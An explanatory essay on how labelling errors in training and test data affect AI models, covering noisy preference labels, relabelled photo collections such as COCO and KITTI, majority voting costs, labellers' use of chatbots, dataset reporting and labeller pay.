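Direct preference optimisation, a common method for training chatbots on labellers' choices between two replies, makes the chosen reply more likely relative to the other. A wrong label therefore shifts the chatbot towards the worse reply. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) cites earlier findings that such data contains considerable noise, and that chatbots follow people's preferences less well as the error rate rises.

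It also lists ways to limit the damage during training. Some methods treat each label as probably right instead of certainly right, some offset the expected errors, and others filter out suspicious pairs. For example, if a developer knows that 10% of labels are wrong at random, and 74% of all labels favour one kind of reply, the true share is (0.74 − 0.10) ÷ 0.80 = 80%. This requires no extra labelling, but it only works if the assumption about the errors is right.

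*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) criticises earlier work for assuming a fixed error rate, when some pairs of replies attract more labelling errors than others. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) also treats the labels as distorted by errors of thinking and social biases. If labellers pick the longer reply in 60% of the pairs where the shorter one is better, the chatbot learns to be long-winded. Correcting for the average error rate would not fix this.

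Experiments with artificial errors mostly test the easier, random kind. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) used labels that mark which of two pairs shows the clearer preference, and flipped 10%, 30% or 50% of them at random. At 50%, which made the labels pure chance, most measures got worse, including how often the chatbot's replies won comparisons. One version's accuracy on familiar data did not fall, perhaps because the noise kept it from fitting the training data too closely.

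### Wrong labels in tests

If 10% of the labels in a two-category test set are wrong at random, a model that is right 95% of the time scores 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 86%. The second term covers items where the model and the label are both wrong and therefore match. A model that is right 90% of the time scores 82%. The better model still scores higher on average, but the gap shrinks from 5 points to 4, and a developer who tests both models on the same items needs nearly 60% more items to detect it.

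Labelling errors that all go in one direction can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose 8% of the test pictures show mopeds, all of which the labellers called bicycles. One model recognises every moped but is wrong on 5% of the pictures, none of which show mopeds, so its true accuracy is 95%. Another calls every moped a bicycle and is wrong on a further 2% of the pictures, so its true accuracy is 90%. Measured against the labels, the first model scores 87% and the second 98%.

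### Four photo collections, relabelled

Something like this happened when Penquitt and colleagues relabelled their four photo collections. The table compares the old labels with the new ones, as percentages of the number of original labels. "Large and clear" means at least 40 pixels tall and easy for the new labellers to name.

| Collection | Missing objects | Missing, large and clear | Badly placed boxes | Wrong names |
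|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 8.4% | 3.6% | 3.8% | 0.1% |
| COCO | 44.1% | 7.3% | 21.0% | 0.7% |
| KITTI | 57.4% | 2.4% | 18.1% | 2.6% |
| Pascal VOC | 11.6% | 2.4% | 7.0% | 0.2% |

Most errors were objects left unlabelled, usually because they were small or hard to recognise. The COCO photographs had 371 labelled carrots before relabelling and 2,039 afterwards, because the original labellers often marked only some of the items in a pile or drew one box around them all. Whether that counts as an error depends on the rule for labelling groups of items. The COCO figure for missing objects may also be too high, because experts who searched a sample of the photographs found that the original labels missed only 13.1% of visible objects.

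Penquitt and colleagues then tested the same models against both sets of labels. The scores below are average precision, on a scale from 0 to 100. A model scores higher when it finds more of the labelled objects and marks fewer things that have no label.

| Model | COCO, old labels | COCO, new labels | KITTI, old labels | KITTI, new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 56.9 | 52.1 | 29.2 | 39.4 |
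| RT-DETR-L | 52.4 | 47.2 | 78.5 | 27.3 |
| YOLOv8-L | 51.7 | 47.8 | 74.7 | 26.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | 47.1 | 43.1 | 65.3 | 26.7 |

They describe the models' rankings as largely stable, which is true of COCO, where only closely matched models swapped places, but not of KITTI. On KITTI, RT-DETR-L led Grounding DINO by 49 points with the old labels and trailed it by 12 with the new ones. Grounding DINO finds objects from a written description and had no extra training on KITTI, whereas the other three models had trained on KITTI's original labels and had probably learned to miss the objects those labels missed. This can't be the whole explanation, because RT-DETR-L's score on large objects also fell, from 80 to 44. The two sets of labels may also differ in where a box should end.

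Better training labels made little difference on the two collections with the fewest errors. When three models trained on the new labels instead of the old ones, their scores on the new labels rose by 0.4 to 1.5 points for Cityscapes and 0.3 to 1.8 for Pascal VOC. For KITTI, their scores rose by 28 to 34 points on the new labels and fell by 36 to 44 on the old ones. A model does best on labels that follow the rules it trained on, so a buyer who uses different rules for training and testing may see a large drop in scores even if every labeller was careful.

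The new labels missed far fewer objects than the old ones, and the labellers, who were in India, were paid €4.50 an hour. This shows that labellers on this pay can improve on well-known collections when several people look for the same objects. Nobody did the same job for more, so it is unclear whether higher pay would have led to even better work.

### What the same money buys

The experiment on building entrances gives a rough basis for comparing remedies. Labellers without an accuracy bonus were right 78.2% of the time, while those with one were right 80.1% of the time and were paid up to two-thirds more. The table shows how accurate a majority vote could be with labellers at each of these levels, assuming that errors are independent and every photograph is equally hard.

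| Method | Accuracy | Labelling cost |
|---|---|---|
| One label | 78.2% | 1 |
| One label with bonus | 80.1% | up to 1.7 |
| Two labels, and a third if they differ | 87.8% | 2.3 |
| Three labels | 87.8% | 3 |
| Three labels with bonus | 89.7% | up to 5 |
| Five labels | 92.7% | 5 |

Asking for a third label only when the first two differ gives the same result as always asking for three, because a third vote can't overturn two that agree. Five labels at ordinary pay are more accurate than three with a bonus, and they cost no more than the maximum for those three. Clear rules helped more than the bonus did in that experiment, and they work well with majority voting. If three labellers are each right 85.6% of the time, as people with clear rules were, their majority vote is right 94.4% of the time.

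Short tasks make repeated labels affordable. In the relabelling project, collecting eleven names for an object took 17 to 21 seconds in total, which costs 2 to 3 euro cents at €4.50 an hour.

Voting helps much less when labellers are barely better than chance. A majority vote among three people who are each right 55% of the time is right only 57.5% of the time. If tripling the pay attracted someone who is right 70% of the time, hiring that one person would be a better use of the same money. This might be the case for medical images or legal questions, and an entry exam could show whether the people who apply at the current rate know enough to do the work.

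Three labels per photograph may also be the wrong choice for training if photographs are free and errors are random. By the rule of thumb above, 300 photographs with one label each are worth about 95 perfect labels, while 100 photographs with three labels each are worth about 57. Repeated labels are more useful when photographs are scarce or when the developer needs an accurate test score.

Another remedy is to use an AI model to select labels for people to check. Penquitt and colleagues listed objects that a model had marked with high confidence but that did not match the original labels. At the best setting for each collection, 28% to 57% of the listed objects were real errors, and the list contained 44% to 62% of all known errors. A reviewer would therefore check two to four objects for each error found, and would still miss about half of the known errors.

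### When everyone makes the same mistake

The figures in the table assume that labellers make different mistakes. Suppose instead that they all misread the rule about ramps and so mislabel the same 10% of photographs. Each must then be right on about 87% of the other photographs to have the same overall accuracy of 78.2%.

| Number of labels | Independent errors | Same mistake on 10% of photographs |
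|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.2% | 78.2% |
| 3 | 87.8% | 85.8% |
| 11 | 98.2% | 89.9% |

In the second case, accuracy cannot rise above 90%, however many people vote. The buyer would see eleven people agree about the ramps and might think those labels were the most reliable in the dataset. When a misunderstanding is milder, voting can lower accuracy. If each labeller is right on only 40% of certain photographs, a majority of three is right on 35% of them.

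Higher pay doesn't help someone who has misread a rule without realising it. A few answers from an expert would reveal the problem, and correcting one sentence in the instructions could fix it for every later photograph.

The way a buyer presents the task can also cause shared mistakes, as with the suggested names in the relabelling project. The researchers also tried a version that mixed objects of all kinds and suggested no names, but each answer took about twice as long. If the piece rate rose to cover the extra time, the buyer would pay about twice as much per answer and the labeller would earn the same per hour.

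### Labellers who use AI

Labellers can now ask a chatbot for the answer, so a buyer who pays for human judgement may get a chatbot's instead. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, looked for signs of chatbot use in surveys that 250 people in the United States answered in July and August 2025. The basic survey paid $1.25 for five minutes, or $15 an hour. They suspected 8% of respondents on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk of using a chatbot for at least one written answer.

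Both platforms offered the same pay, and respondents on both had approval ratings above 98%, so neither pay nor approval ratings explain the difference. The groups had only about 50 people each, and Xu and Malkin relied on signs such as pasted text, which suggest chatbot use but don't prove it. They found no suspected cases in a separate Prolific group that was asked not to use AI. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk lowered the quality of the answers.

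Researchers who collect written answers online often suspect that some came from AI. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from online workers, 44 had seen answers they thought came from AI. The share was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, so less experienced researchers may have missed such answers. Six of the 44 kept the suspect answers in their data without treating them differently. Over a third of the 100 had used online workers to produce data for training AI models.

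These two surveys concern written text. Ticking a box leaves fewer traces, so chatbot use may be harder to detect in ordinary labelling. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested how AI suggestions supplied by the buyer affect labels. In the study, 410 labellers recruited on Prolific marked themes, such as vaccine hesitancy, in quotes from community conversations. Some saw themes suggested by an AI model, and others saw no suggestions.

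The suggestions did not save time. In the main dataset, people took 54 seconds per quote without them and 66 to 91 seconds with them, although those who saw suggestions also had to rate them. People who saw suggestions felt more confident, and their labels moved strongly towards the model's. Taking the majority label from five people did not remove the model's influence. When Schroeder and colleagues used these labels to test the model that had made the suggestions, its score went up.

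When labellers copy a model's answers, the model can appear to improve on a test even though the labels have got worse. Suppose a model is right on 80% of questions with two possible answers, and labellers working alone are right on 90%. The model would agree with their labels 74% of the time. If the labellers copy the model's answer on half the questions, the accuracy of the labels falls to 85%, but the model agrees with them 87% of the time.

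Copying can also make labels more accurate, if the model is better at the task than the labeller. Current models are much stronger than GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, which made the suggestions in this experiment. But if labellers copy a model's answers, a buyer could get the same answers from the model directly. And if three labellers copy the same chatbot, their three votes provide no more information than one.

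None of these studies varied pay, so they don't show whether a higher rate reduces copying. At 10 cents a label, someone who spends 30 seconds reading each item earns $12 an hour, while someone who pastes a chatbot's answer every 5 seconds earns $72. Doubling the rate doubles the gain from copying, but it also gives labellers more to lose if the buyer finds out. An accuracy bonus rewards copying whenever the chatbot is more accurate than the labeller, because gold questions can't show where an answer came from.

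### Can a dataset's user judge the risk?

People who use a dataset usually did not commission it, so they depend on what its makers report. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,667 labelling tasks in 1,603 papers on language processing. The table shows how often the papers gave certain details.

| Detail reported | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Type of labeller, such as online workers or students | 86.9% | 91.7% |
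| Whether labellers received pay | 37.5% | 63.3% |
| A specific amount of pay | 18.1% | 31.8% |
| Country of residence | 11.9% | 14.7% |
| Training for labellers | 12.9% | 21.0% |
| Full instructions | 20.1% | 39.8% |
| Number of labellers per item | 68.9% | 63.2% |

Reporting on pay has improved a lot, but most papers still don't say how much labellers earned. Those that do may give a price per item or a total instead of an hourly rate. Readers also need to know where the labellers lived to judge what the money meant to them, and at most 14.7% of the recent tasks were reported with both pay and location.

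An AI model extracted these details from the papers. Its answers matched a human-checked reference set in about 80% of cases, which is about as often as two people working independently agreed with each other. The real reporting rates may be lower, because Kunilovskaya and colleagues chose papers whose titles or abstracts mentioned human labelling. The review covers only published research, so it can't show what companies disclose about their own training data.

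In the same project, researchers spent about €6,300 worth of their time labelling the 41 papers in the reference set, or €154 a paper, including getting a second opinion and settling disagreements. Running the model on the large collection of 1,603 papers cost €8,300, or about €5 a paper. But the researchers needed the 41 papers to know how far to trust the model.

Experiments on pay have found mixed results, so a dataset's user could not judge how accurate the labels are from the pay alone. The instructions would be more useful because they help a user spot doubtful rules, as would the number of labellers per item, which helps a user estimate how much error voting can correct. The share of papers that report the number of labellers has fallen slightly.

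### Should better data be the reason for better pay?

Unions and some researchers argue that treating labellers better would improve AI. AWU-CWA and TechEquity conclude from their US survey that labellers' lack of control over their work makes AI systems riskier. The survey shows hardship, with 86% of labellers worried about meeting their financial responsibilities and a quarter relying on public assistance. But it did not measure the accuracy of their labels, and the two organisations most directly blame short time limits and poor training. A company could fix both without raising the hourly rate, though longer time limits would mean paying for more hours.

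*Better pay, clearer guidance* makes an economic case to developers for both higher pay and clearer instructions, but the evidence for clearer instructions is much stronger. *Are We The Baddies?* (2025), which discusses academic surveys on Mechanical Turk, suggests that researchers who complain about poor answers may be getting "the data we deserve". It also suggests that adequate pay is more ethical and shows participants that their answers matter.

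The practical argument can persuade buyers who wouldn't raise pay for the labellers' sake, but it makes fair pay depend on experimental results that could go the other way. By the arithmetic above, a buyer who cares only about accuracy would do better to hire five people at the ordinary rate than three at a higher one. The same reasoning would also support paying wages late, because image labellers in Lagos who were owed wages worked slightly more accurately than those paid on time.

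The reply is that people should be able to live on a full day's work whether or not better pay makes their labels more accurate. Minimum wage laws don't require proof that higher pay makes workers more careful. This argument also covers labellers who already do excellent work for very little money. A buyer interested only in accuracy would have no reason to pay them more.

Fair pay can still reduce accuracy when the budget is fixed. Doubling the rate would cut the number of labels per photograph from eleven to five. If errors are independent and the raise doesn't change how anyone works, accuracy would fall from about 98% to 93%. A buyer could make up some of that loss by writing clearer instructions or requesting extra labels only where the first few disagree.
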